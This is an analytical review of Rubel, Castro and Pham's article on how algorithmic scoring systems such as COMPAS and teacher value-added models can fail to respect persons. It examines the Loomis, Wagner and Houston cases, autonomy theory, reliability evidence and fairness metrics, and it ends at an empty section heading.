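# "Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons" by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham

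## The question, the court cases and the idea of autonomy

*Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* is a 2020 article by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham in the journal *Social Theory and Practice*. It is about algorithmic decision systems, which are computer procedures, together with the people and institutions using them, that score or sort people for decisions about them. Some judges consult such systems when they sentence offenders, and some school districts have used them to decide which teachers to keep. When the article appeared, much of the writing on the ethics of these systems dealt with bias and harm. Rubel and colleagues argue that the systems can also wrong people by failing to respect them as persons, who set their own values and can keep fair terms with others. The article's four arguments are that a system may govern people in ways they could not reasonably endorse,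 withhold information owed to them, judge individuals by group results, and let decision-makers hide their own role.

### The puzzle of Eric Loomis

The article opens with the criminal case of Eric Loomis. One night in February 2013, a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun twice into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He and Loomis then crashed the car into a snowbank and ran, as Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), the book that grew out of the article. Loomis said he had joined the other man only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to weigh them at sentencing.

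The judge ordered a background report on Loomis, and it came with a score sheet from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now part of Equivant, made COMPAS. Loomis scored as high risk on every scale, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation.

It seems to Rubel and colleagues that Loomis "was wronged", but it is not obvious how. The judge later stated that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, so the tool may not have affected his sentence. Racial bias probably did not count against him either, because he is white and the tool appears to disadvantage Black defendants.

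Both premises are a little weaker than they look. The first relies on what the judge said at a hearing after Loomis had challenged the sentence. At sentencing, the judge had listed the risk tools among his reasons. But Loomis's lawyer conceded on appeal that he would not have contested the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. As for bias, sex was at issue as well as race. Loomis complained in court that the tool took his sex into account, and the two sides could not agree on how it did so because the method was secret.

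The puzzle remains despite these doubts if one reads it as a supposition. Suppose the score changed nothing and the tool was not biased against Loomis. Would he still have a complaint? Rubel and colleagues grant in a footnote that any wrong is a harm in a broad enough sense, since it sets back a person's moral interests. But they claim that the wrong to Loomis does not reduce to material loss, physical or psychological damage, or discrimination.

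In the teachers' case, by contrast, the harm is obvious, but it is harder to explain why a teacher who loses her job over a low score has been wronged. Schools may sometimes be justified in dismissing teachers, and a flawed scoring method may spread its errors evenly among them.

### What the two kinds of score measure

COMPAS uses information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview, including prior arrests, age at first arrest, employment, housing stability, substance abuse and criminal associates. It produces three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. A separate part of the report identifies needs such as housing or treatment. Loomis's sheet listed 21 questions with answers, which included twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check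 those answers but not how the program weighed them, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. Each bar shows the level of risk for a group of people with records similar to the defendant's, rather than a forecast for him as an individual.

A value-added model is a statistical model that estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores. In a typical version, analysts fit a regression of roughly this form:

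pupil's score = prediction from past scores and background + teacher's effect + error

The middle term is the "value added", the difference, positive or negative, between how a teacher's pupils do and how their past results predicted they would do. Its accuracy as a measure of the teacher's effect depends on how well the first term captures what teachers do not control, such as poverty or a crowded classroom, because whatever the first term misses can end up in the value added.

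The version used in Houston took the difference between the average growth of a teacher's pupils and the statewide average for the same grade or course, then divided it by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A quotient of 2 or more earned the top rating of five, and anything below −2 earned the bottom one. A quotient between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average. So a teacher whose pupils beat the average by 3 points would rate "above" if the standard error were 2 (a quotient of 1.5) but average if it were 4 (0.75). Such cut-offs can also separate teachers whose scores do not differ meaningfully. The teachers' expert in the Houston case gave the example of −2.01 and −1.99, which fall in different categories.

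### Wisconsin v. Loomis

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on the grounds that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from testing its accuracy, that it assessed him using group data, and that it used his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent, but it limited how judges may use the tool. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as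 high-risk.

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is hard to draw in Loomis's own case, because the trial judge cited the scores while ruling out probation, which comes close to the use the conditions forbid. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand because it read the record as showing that the judge had given the scores little or no weight.

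Loomis was sentenced to eleven years, six of them in confinement, not the sixteen and a half that Rubel and colleagues reach in their book by adding his two terms. A footnote in the court's opinion gives four years for fleeing (two in confinement, two under supervision) and seven for the car (four and three), to run one after the other. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* also reports six years in prison. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years, so "Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons" makes the sentence sound harsher than it was by describing it as "in the maximum range", though the moral argument does not depend on its length.

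The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. No later ruling appears to have overturned the decision, so it most likely still governs sentencing in Wisconsin in 2026. The tool itself is certainly still around: in fiscal year 2025 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections was using COMPAS from intake onwards to assess risk and plan programmes and supervision, which is closer to the job Northpointe designed it for. (Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the Loomis opinion, was a mentor of Rubel's. He thanks her in the book and adds that her authorship does not affect the analysis.)

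### Two lawsuits over teachers' scores

In 2011, Tennessee began evaluating its teachers partly on value-added scores from one to five. Many teachers, perhaps more than half, taught subjects without a state test. For most of these teachers, the state instead used a school-wide score, which reflected how all the school's pupils had done in the tested subjects.

Theresa Wagner taught physical education in Nashville and Jennifer Braeuner taught art in Anderson County. Both had top overall ratings in 2011–12 and 2012–13. The next year, the school-wide score at each of their schools dropped from five to one. Observers still rated both women's teaching highly, but their overall ratings fell to three. Wagner did not receive the performance bonus she had earned in the two previous years, and Braeuner became ineligible for tenure for the time being. Neither had taught the subjects that caused the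 drop, and the school-wide scores also covered pupils they had never taught.

They sued, with their unions, under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee took their account as true but dismissed the claims against every defendant except the Anderson County school board, which had not joined the request to dismiss. The judge, Aleta Trauger, applied rational basis review, which upholds a policy if a court can conceive of any rational link, however weak, between it and a legitimate aim of government. She suggested that a good gym teacher might send healthier and more attentive pupils into the mathematics exam. To fail the test, a state would have to do something like grade its teachers on the exam scores of pupils in Arizona, or on whether the local baseball team had a winning season.

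Trauger explained to lay readers that "rational" in this sense does not mean sensible, fair or supported by evidence. She called it "very unfair" that Nashville allegedly kept using school-wide scores for teachers whose subjects had their own approved measure. She left the remedy to the legislature, which had already reduced the weight of the scores more than once.

The Houston teachers had a different complaint and were more successful. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District scored teachers with a model owned by the software company SAS, and for a time the score made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective by the model. Over three years, between 20 and 25 percent of these teachers left each year.

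The district denied dismissing anyone on the basis of the scores alone. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the record indicated otherwise. Four teachers, for instance, had received letters proposing termination for lack of student progress or for insufficient growth "as reflected by value-added scores". In the book, Rubel and colleagues report that the court found the scores were the sole basis for all the departures. The evidence in the opinion is narrower. It identifies twelve union members whose contracts ended over low scores, all of whom resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any formal termination proceedings.

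According to the court, SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district never audited the scores it received. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but told teachers it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change everyone else's results. Since each score depended on all the others, a teacher who wanted to prove hers wrong would also have needed the data behind her colleagues' scores.

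These facts bore on the teachers' procedural due process claim. Procedural due process requires government to give people notice and a meaningful chance to answer before it takes away their liberty or property, which here included a teacher's contract. The district had asked the court to throw out the whole suit without a trial. The judge refused on this claim but granted the request on the rest, including the claim that the scoring method was irrational, for much the same reasons as Trauger. He used strong language about the teachers' position, but his ruling sent the due process claim to trial and did not decide it.

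The parties settled without a trial in October 2017. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as grounds for termination, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the ban applies for as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge her score, so using a model open to inspection would not breach the agreement.

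In both teachers' cases, the judges upheld the scoring methods as rational. The Houston teachers got further because nobody outside SAS could check the results. The legal tests were whether a policy had some conceivable point and whether people could answer the case against them, and much possible unfairness falls outside both. Rubel and colleagues say they are making a moral argument about such disputes, not analyzing legal doctrine. They therefore need an account of what institutions owe the people they score, which they base on autonomy.

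### Autonomy in the article

In the article, autonomy is at least the ability to govern oneself. An autonomous person can form her own sense of what matters and, where she sees fit, make the important decisions of her life accordingly. Agency, the capacity to act, is broader, since a person can act without governing herself.

The idea of autonomy owes much to Immanuel Kant. For Kant, a person acts autonomously when she follows principles that she could also will as law for everyone. She gives herself the principles that bind her.

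The article departs from Kant on where this capacity comes from. Like a number of more recent philosophers, Rubel and colleagues hold that self-government is socially situated. People learn to value things under conditions that may develop or stunt that ability. Their society limits which ideas of a good life are available to them, and even people with settled values may have no opportunity to live by them. Rubel and colleagues conclude that because self-government matters and depends on social conditions, a society that fails to supply them has a moral problem. They do not think autonomy matters less because upbringing and circumstance shape it.

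Autonomy in this sense explains some familiar wrongs. When deceiving someone is wrong, it is partly because the deception bypasses her ability to decide for her own reasons. Paternalism is objectionable because it replaces a person's judgement with someone else's, out of some distrust of her ability to run her life.

The claims have a limit, which the article takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. He distinguished the capacity for autonomy and its successful exercise from autonomy as an ideal. People can govern themselves badly or at others' expense, but the ideal requires each person's self-government to be compatible with that of everyone else in the community. Without this limit, a defendant could object to any sentence, and an incompetent teacher to any dismissal, simply because it went against their wishes.

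Other writers on algorithms and autonomy had asked mainly whether such systems manipulate people's choices. That question has little bearing on Loomis's case, because COMPAS informed someone else's decision about him and did not steer any of his own. Rubel and colleagues instead ask what respect for persons requires and what responsibilities people have when they act. They call their conception of autonomy minimal and compatible with a wide range of views, which is an advantage because philosophers disagree so widely about autonomy. But the conception settles little by itself, since someone could accept it and still think that a judge owes a defendant only a correct sentence.

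### From the article to the book

The article was part of a longer project. A 2018 workshop paper by Rubel, Castro and Pham listed six ways in which algorithmic decisions can conflict with agency, autonomy and respect for persons. In 2019 they published a conference paper and then a full journal article on "agency laundering", their term for obscuring one's responsibility for a decision by handing the decision to a process and crediting that process with qualities such as neutrality. The 2020 article cut the list to four, the last of which is agency laundering.

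The book followed in 2021. Chapters 3, 4 and 7 develop the article's arguments, though most of chapter 7 reproduces the 2019 journal article. The Loomis, Wagner and Houston cases recur throughout the book. Chapter 5 is about how information technology can threaten freedom, which Rubel, Castro and Pham understand as self-government without domination by others. Chapter 6 discusses whether social media companies may demote fake news or break up echo chambers for the sake of their users' beliefs, and chapter 8 is about the legitimacy of democratic government.

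Chapter 2 discusses autonomy at greater length than the article does. Philosophers use the word in two rather different senses, which Rubel and colleagues try to reconcile in what they call an "ecumenical view". Psychological autonomy concerns whether a person is competent to reason and choose, and whether the values she acts on are authentically her own. Personal autonomy concerns her situation, in particular whether social conditions support her in acting on those values. Braeuner's case shows why an account of scoring systems would benefit from both. Nothing in it suggests that she was confused about what she valued or unable to pursue it competently, but her situation changed when her prospects of tenure came to depend on test results in subjects she did not teach.

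## When people could not reasonably endorse a decision system

Braeuner's lost chance at tenure does not by itself show that anyone wronged her, because people's prospects often depend on things outside their control. Rubel and colleagues connect autonomy to wrongdoing by asking what reasons a person could accept for the way an institution treats her.

People set their own values, so a teacher has a claim to build her life around what matters to her, which for many teachers includes teaching. Respecting her means not blocking or bypassing her efforts to do so without good reason. She can also keep to fair terms of cooperation as long as others do, so a good reason is one she could accept, either because it fits her own values or because it belongs to a fair arrangement. Deceiving her fails this standard, and so does putting her in circumstances she could not endorse as fair if she had the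 choice. A school district therefore wrongs a teacher if it fires her on the basis of a system she could not reasonably endorse.

The word "reasonably" carries over Feinberg's limit, so an incompetent teacher still has no veto, because she trained for a profession whose purpose is to educate children, and fair terms would require schools to identify teachers who cannot do that. The article does not specify how rational or well informed the imagined endorser has to be. This could affect which systems pass the test, since a teacher who knew how much pupils stood to gain from a system might endorse it when a teacher who knew only her own score would not.

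### IMPACT and the three criteria

The main example is IMPACT, the system the District of Columbia Public Schools uses to rate teachers. The district fired roughly the bottom 2 percent of teachers by IMPACT score in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5 percent in 2011. Rubel and colleagues see the appeal of the system, which was meant to judge teachers by their effectiveness and not by how well they got on with administrators. But they argue, on three grounds, that teachers could not reasonably endorse it.

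One factor is reliability, which they use in the everyday sense of consistent accuracy. Part of a teacher's IMPACT score was a value-added estimate, and they doubt that it can distinguish bad teaching from the effects of poverty. When IMPACT began, 88 percent of pupils in the city's poorest ward came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest. Fewer teachers in the poorest ward earned the "high performing" label.

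Whether people are responsible for their scores also matters. Suppose a system measures pupils' learning reliably and two teachers score badly. One assigned work that did not fit the curriculum, while the other had a classroom without air-conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score, and Rubel and colleagues think teachers could not endorse a system that treats the two alike.

Rubel, Castro and Pham call the stakes perhaps the most important factor. Teachers might accept quite a poor measure if they received their value-added scores privately, for their own information, and the scores never affected promotion or dismissal. They have less reason to accept one when a score can end a career. Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher in the district, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as a model for others. The same year, her value-added score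 pulled her overall rating down to average.

Value-added scores counted for less in IMPACT than the article suggests. Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, report that about 83 percent of the district's general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, because suitable test data existed only for reading and mathematics in grades four to eight. For most teachers, classroom observations made up 75 percent of the overall IMPACT score.

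If a teacher had a value-added score, it counted for half of her overall score. Each component ran from 1 to 4, and the district multiplied the weighted average by 100. In the first three years, it immediately dismissed anyone who scored below 175, and dismissed anyone who scored between 175 and 249 two years in a row. A teacher with top marks on everything else and the lowest possible value-added mark would have scored 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 250, just enough to count as "effective". If her other marks had averaged 3, she would have scored 200 and had a year to improve. So a wrong value-added score could lead the district to dismiss a decent teacher, but not one who got top marks from observers and administrators.

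### The same criteria applied to COMPAS

Researchers linked to Northpointe reported in 2009 that COMPAS was accurate in about 68 percent of cases, which Rubel and colleagues call only moderately reliable. The figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If 60 percent of defendants never reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be correct 60 percent of the time.

They put more weight on responsibility. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how old the defendant was when his parents separated, who raised him, whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested, whether a parent had a drug or alcohol problem, and whether friends or family in his neighbourhood have been victims of crime. The defendant is not responsible for any of this. But the answers are also used in the part of the report that identifies his needs, so a given answer did not necessarily raise his risk score, and this is hard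 to check because the weights are secret.

The stakes are high because prison is the harshest punishment Wisconsin has. Northpointe warned against using COMPAS for sentencing, and Loomis's background report stated that the scores were meant to identify offenders who could benefit from help and to plan supervision. An offender could more plausibly endorse using a rough measure to decide who gets drug treatment or housing than to decide a sentence.

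### Accuracy about results and accuracy about people

Rubel and colleagues claim that teachers could not endorse IMPACT even if its value-added scores were reliable. But a test can accurately measure how much a class learned and still be a poor guide to how much of that learning was due to the teacher. In the air-conditioning example, the system measures the learning correctly, but the school wrongly takes the low score as a sign of bad teaching. That is still an inaccuracy, so the example does not show that teachers would have to reject a system that was accurate about them. Rubel and colleagues partly concede this in a note, where they grant that reliability matters in the example too, and that teachers could accept a system in which their jobs depended on something beyond their control, such as a falling population.

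Similarly, if a model fully separated the effects of hunger and homelessness from those of teaching, a teacher in a poor ward could no longer object that the district was blaming her for the effects of poverty.

A better example appears in chapter 3 of the book, *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*. Suppose pupils do better when their teacher brings snacks to every class or repairs the air-conditioner herself. A teacher who does neither contributes less, and an accurate score would show it, but her school cannot reasonably expect her to do these things. Here responsibility matters independently of accuracy. But responsibility depends on what an employer may reasonably ask, and Rubel and colleagues write that they cannot give an informative general account of that.

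COMPAS also fits the claim better than IMPACT does. Even if having a parent in prison did raise the odds of reoffending, and a forecast that used this fact were correct, a defendant could still object to being given a longer sentence because of what his father did. Someone who thinks that prison exists to keep dangerous people away from others will find the objection weaker. Rubel and colleagues claim only that a system becomes harder to endorse as it uses more factors outside a defendant's control, not that judges must ignore all such factors.

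The argument against COMPAS could therefore hold even if COMPAS were perfectly accurate, whereas the argument against IMPACT depends mostly on the empirical claim that teachers' value-added scores are inaccurate.

### How accurate value-added scores are

Rubel and colleagues cite the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) for the finding that teachers account for about 1 to 14 percent of the variability in test scores. In their introduction, they take this to mean that the rankings are overwhelmingly due to factors other than teaching. But the range describes how much of the variation in pupils' scores comes from differences between teachers, not the models' error rate. A model can precisely measure a factor that accounts for only a small share of the variation. The statisticians also warn against concluding that teachers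 have little effect.

The same statement does contain evidence of measurement error. Value-added scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. In the few studies that assigned teachers to classes at random, the correlation between a teacher's earlier score and her new pupils' gains was positive but generally below 0.5. More years of data reduce the random error, but they don't correct the score of a teacher whom the model rates too low every year because of the kind of pupils she teaches.

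People disagree about how often that happens. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) lists the assumptions behind one of the SAS models, including that a pupil's score depends only on the effects of current and past teachers. This assumption looks absurd for a child whose family has just lost its home, but it does less harm if a pupil's earlier scores already reflect most of what makes her circumstances different.

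*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) is the largest test of this. The researchers used more than 18 million test scores from 2.5 million pupils in a large American city between 1989 and 2009, and matched most of the pupils to their parents' tax records. They defined forecast bias as the percentage by which a better-rated teacher's actual effect falls short of the predicted effect. If a teacher whom the model rates one point higher raises scores by only 0.6 points more on average, the bias is 40 percent.

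Chetty and colleagues tested the ratings for bias by looking at what happened when teachers changed schools, a substitute for the ideal test, random assignment. If the ratings are unbiased, then when a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves, the next fourth-grade class should do worse than the last by about as much as the ratings imply, and it did. They estimated a bias of 2.6 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero, with an upper bound of 9.1 percent. In models that left out pupils' earlier scores, the bias exceeded 40 percent. Once a model included those scores, leaving out family income and other parental characteristics made almost no difference.

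Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced these results with North Carolina data but rejected the inference. He found that when teachers moved, the preparation of the incoming pupils tended to change too, so the moves were not a fair substitute for random assignment. After adjusting for this, he estimated a moderate bias, with a variance perhaps 10 to 35 percent as large as that of teachers' true effects.

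Much of the teachers' complaint holds even on the more favourable estimate. A forecast can be right on average across thousands of teachers but badly wrong about many of them, and each dismissal affects an individual teacher. Chetty and colleagues also caution that high stakes may make the scores less reliable, for instance if teachers change their behaviour to raise them. But their results weaken the charge that value-added models attribute the effects of poverty to bad teaching. The article is also wrong, at least about Washington, to describe these models as using only annual test scores, because the model there adjusted for the traits of pupils and their classmates.

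### What IMPACT did, and what it measures now

Dee and Wyckoff asked whether the system improved teaching. They compared teachers who scored just below 250 points, whom the district threatened with dismissal, with unthreatened teachers who scored just above. Since a difference of a point or two is largely luck, later differences between the groups probably come from the threat. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Threatened teachers who stayed improved by 0.27 of a standard deviation.

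The working paper measured improvement using IMPACT itself, and its result applies only to teachers near the cutoff. The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse (WWC 2014) found that the paper did not meet its standards, because it lacked the information needed to check that the groups were comparable at the outset. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff 2019) again found that the threat of dismissal led more low-rated teachers to leave, but its evidence that those who returned improved was more qualified.

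These gains matter to the moral argument because pupils also have a stake in fair terms. In *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2011) estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent by value-added with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by more than $250,000 in present value. Rothstein considers the long-run results too sensitive to the choice of controls to support strong conclusions. If they are roughly right, however, a teacher who rejects every imperfect system is asking pupils to accept a considerable loss, and Rubel and colleagues give that loss little attention when they assess IMPACT.

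The district has since changed the system in ways that address some of their objections. Starting in 2012–13, it cut the weight of individual value-added scores from 50 to 35 percent after teachers complained, according to District of Columbia Public Schools' *IMPACT Plus*. It also dropped the school-wide value-added score because teachers had almost no control over it. That was essentially Wagner and Braeuner's grievance in Tennessee. In 2014–15 and 2015–16, individual value-added scores did not count while teachers got used to a new test.

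It seems to have returned afterwards. District of Columbia Public Schools' *IMPACT*, a guidebook from the years of the new test, lists it alongside results on assessments that teachers choose themselves. A more recent edition describes a teaching framework called Essential Practices and includes pupil surveys for some teachers. The system is under discussion again, and a working group on teacher evaluation is due to meet on December 14, 2026, according to DC Day Night's *Notice of Meeting of DCPS Educator Evaluation and Performance Working Group* (2026).

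### The Reasonable Endorsement Test

In the book, Rubel and colleagues turn the argument into a general principle, the Reasonable Endorsement Test. Under this test, an action is morally permissible only if it would fit principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse.

Rubel, Castro and Pham assemble the test from several theories. Kant held that one must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Derek Parfit took this to mean, at its core, that it is wrong to treat anyone in a way to which she could not rationally consent. He also restated the Golden Rule to require imagining oneself in the position of everyone an action affects. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society without knowing their own place in it. They take from him the idea that persons are both rational, with aims of their own, and reasonable, willing to keep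 fair terms if others do. T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Scanlon's version requires people to compare burdens. If an arrangement is hard on me but every alternative is at least as hard on someone else, I may have no reasonable ground for rejecting it. Rubel and colleagues write that "could reasonably endorse" plays a similar role. But a devoted teacher might reasonably accept a very harsh system for her pupils' sake, while a colleague could reasonably refuse it. Such a system could pass a test of what people could endorse and still fail Scanlon's. Rubel and colleagues expect the different principles to agree in the cases they discuss, and they are probably right about Loomis and the teachers.

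The book also changes how the criteria work. According to a note in the article, violating any of the three criteria makes the use of an algorithm morally problematic. This conflicts with the example of the private score, which teachers might accept although it is unreliable. According to the corresponding note in the book, each criterion is only relevant, which fits the examples better. However, the end of the chapter again calls the criteria necessary conditions. A sliding scale seems the most plausible reading, where the more a person stands to lose, the more accurate the system must be and the less it may depend on things she cannot help.

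### Relative burden

The book's fourth criterion, relative burden, asks whether a system burdens some groups more than others without justification. A burden can be unjustified because it is arbitrary, as when a test marks down English teachers for no reason related to its purpose. It can also reflect a distinction that is morally indefensible in itself. For example, if small children respond less well to male teachers, however good, a school should not penalise the men. Finally, a burden can add to a disadvantage that a group already has, such as poverty or racial discrimination.

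Some evidence suggests that teacher evaluation imposes such burdens. In Ohio in 2011–12, two-thirds of low-poverty districts had positive value-added scores under the system Houston also used, while two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones. This could mean that the model was biased or that teaching was worse in poor districts. In Washington, 90 percent of the turnover among low-performing teachers was in high-poverty schools, according to Education Next's *D.C.’s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* (2017). This turnover is a heavy burden on the staff of those schools, but it may have benefited their pupils.

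Rubel and colleagues avoid calling their fourth criterion "fairness" because they regard fairness as a conclusion. If everyone could reasonably endorse a system, it is fair, so making fairness a condition of endorsement would be circular. The word also has different meanings. A delicatessen that serves customers strictly by ticket number is fair in a formal sense, but it may still be unfair to a customer who cannot stand in line. Statistical definitions of fairness can also conflict, as they did in the debate over COMPAS.

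In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly identified Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and White defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rates. ProPublica applied a standard called classification parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Northpointe applied calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

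Both can be right about the same tool. The chapter illustrates this with an imaginary system called SIMPLE COMPAS, which sorts 450 defendants into two categories.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 | 150 |
| High risk | 200, of whom 160 reoffend | 50, of whom 40 reoffend |
| Low risk | 100, of whom 20 reoffend | 100, of whom 20 reoffend |
| Reoffending rate, high risk | 80% | 80% |
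| Reoffending rate, low risk | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly high risk, as a share of all defendants in the group | 40 of 300 (13.3%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
| Wrongly high risk, as a share of non-reoffenders in the group | 40 of 120 (33%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |

SIMPLE COMPAS is calibrated, since each category has the same reoffending rate for both races. But a Black defendant is twice as likely as a White one to be a non-reoffender with a high-risk label. Rubel and colleagues use this comparison, which takes all defendants as the base. ProPublica's kind of measure looks only at people who did not reoffend, and there the gap is threefold. The cause is that 60 percent of the Black defendants reoffend and only 40 percent of the White ones, so a calibrated tool puts more Black defendants in the high-risk category, including more who will not reoffend. (The chapter describes the low-risk category as mostly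 White, but on these numbers it is half White.)

Rubel and colleagues then suppose that Black and White people use illegal drugs at similar rates but that the police stop and search Black people more. The tool still predicts arrests well, so they conclude that its flaw cannot be unreliability. That conclusion is hasty, because if White drug users reoffend without getting caught, the tool predicts arrests accurately but not offending.

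Rubel and colleagues isolate relative burden by comparing SIMPLE COMPAS with EVEN COMPAS. EVEN COMPAS is equally well calibrated, but the police do not discriminate, and the tool wrongly labels both groups high risk at the rate that only Black defendants faced under SIMPLE COMPAS. This requires it to label two-thirds of each group high risk. It would wrongly label 20 of 150 White defendants high risk instead of 10, while the rate for Black defendants would stay at 13.3 percent. Rubel and colleagues find SIMPLE COMPAS objectionable and EVEN COMPAS possibly acceptable, although EVEN COMPAS is worse for White defendants and no better for Black ones.

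It is hard to see how making some people worse off and nobody better off could be an improvement in itself. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality. The comparison does not really answer it, because it changes the policing along with the distribution of errors. If the police went on discriminating and officials added White defendants to the high-risk category until the error rates matched, few people would call the result an improvement. SIMPLE COMPAS is objectionable, it seems, because its burden comes from discriminatory policing. The better remedy would be for the police to stop Black people as rarely as they stop White people, which could bring the Black error rate down to 6.7 percent without making White defendants worse off.

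Relative burden also gives little support to Loomis's own case. Rubel and colleagues accept that he did not carry the extra burden himself, and they side with the court against his complaint about the use of sex, since ignoring sex could overstate the risk that women pose. They argue that COMPAS still fails the test because some Black defendants could not reasonably endorse it. This gives Wisconsin a reason to stop using the tool on anyone, but it does not explain how using it wronged Loomis in particular.

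## What people are owed in information about decisions

Loomis's own complaint was largely about secrecy. Critics of algorithmic systems often call for transparency, but Rubel and colleagues think these calls are incomplete unless they explain why transparency matters. Publishing a program's code, letting auditors examine it and telling people how officials use it are different measures, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of transparency. Transparency may help the public hold officials to account, and Rubel and colleagues argue that it is also part of respecting the people a system scores.

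### Acting and understanding

To live by her values, a person needs information about the important parts of her life, partly so that she can act. Rubel and colleagues use the term "practical agency" for the ability to take actions that realise one's values. An employee who cares about building a career has to know how her organisation works and how to do her job, and a supervisor who keeps this information from her hinders her.

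People also need information to understand their lives, even where they cannot change them. Rubel, Castro and Pham call the ability to understand one's life cognitive agency, and they support its importance with an argument from the philosopher Thomas Hill. Hill held that deceiving someone is an affront to her autonomy even if it makes no difference to what she does. Suppose a friend tells a novelist that a publisher rejected her book for lack of money, when the editor thought it was dull. She would have started her next book either way, and the lie spares her feelings, but it leaves her mistaken about her own situation.

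Rubel and colleagues extend Hill's argument from lying to withholding information, which they say can prevent someone from understanding her situation just as much as deceit can. The effects may plausibly be the same, but it does not follow that the two are equally wrong. A liar gives someone a false belief, whereas a person who is told nothing may know that something is missing, as Loomis knew that the weights in COMPAS were secret. People also often keep useful information to themselves without wronging anyone. Rubel and colleagues accept this in the book. Someone who wants to eat better needs recipes, but nobody thwarts her agency by failing to supply them.

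The argument is stronger when the party that stays silent also made the decision. A school district that rates a teacher ineffective produced the rating she needs to understand, and it can get an explanation more easily than she can. Its silence can also mislead her, because she may well take an official rating as a measured fact about her teaching. If the district knows that the ratings have large errors and does not mention them, its silence is close to Hill's lie. So the extension supports a duty for institutions to inform the people they judge, but not a general duty to inform.

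### The Houston teachers and Loomis

The Houston teachers complained that the scoring system was too vague to show them how to get better ratings. Knowing how it worked could have supported their practical agency by helping them adjust their teaching to the district's goals, or by giving them grounds to attack the system in court, in public or in collective bargaining. The book adds that teachers who had left could have used the information to persuade other schools that their departure was not evidence of bad teaching.

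As for cognitive agency, Rubel and colleagues suggest that a dismissed teacher who knew the model was flawed might keep her sense of self-worth more easily. That benefit disappears if the model was right about her. Cognitive agency would still be a reason to tell her, because it is about seeing one's situation correctly, and Hill's objection to kind lies assumes that the truth can hurt. In Tennessee, Wagner and Braeuner knew that a school-wide score had pulled down their ratings. Knowing this did not bring back Wagner's bonus, but it let both women see that the score did not assess their own teaching.

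Loomis based his claim on *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a trial court had sentenced a man to death based partly on a report it did not disclose. The US Supreme Court objected that the defendant "had no opportunity to deny or explain" the information in the report. Loomis argued that he was in the same position, because COMPAS's formula was secret and nobody had tested the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin.

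The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Northpointe's guide explained what information went into the scores. Most of it was either fixed, like a criminal record, or came from Loomis's own answers, so the court concluded that he could check it. The court thought a written warning was enough to address the lack of a Wisconsin study.

The comparison with *Gardner* is imperfect, since Loomis had seen his report. Rubel and colleagues write that he did not know whether the information fed into COMPAS was accurate, but he could at least check his own answers and deny any that were wrong. However, the court's reply covers only the inputs. Even if his answers were correct, they would not have told him whether the program processed them properly or how well the result predicts reoffending in Wisconsin, and he could not explain the score.

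### The book's principles

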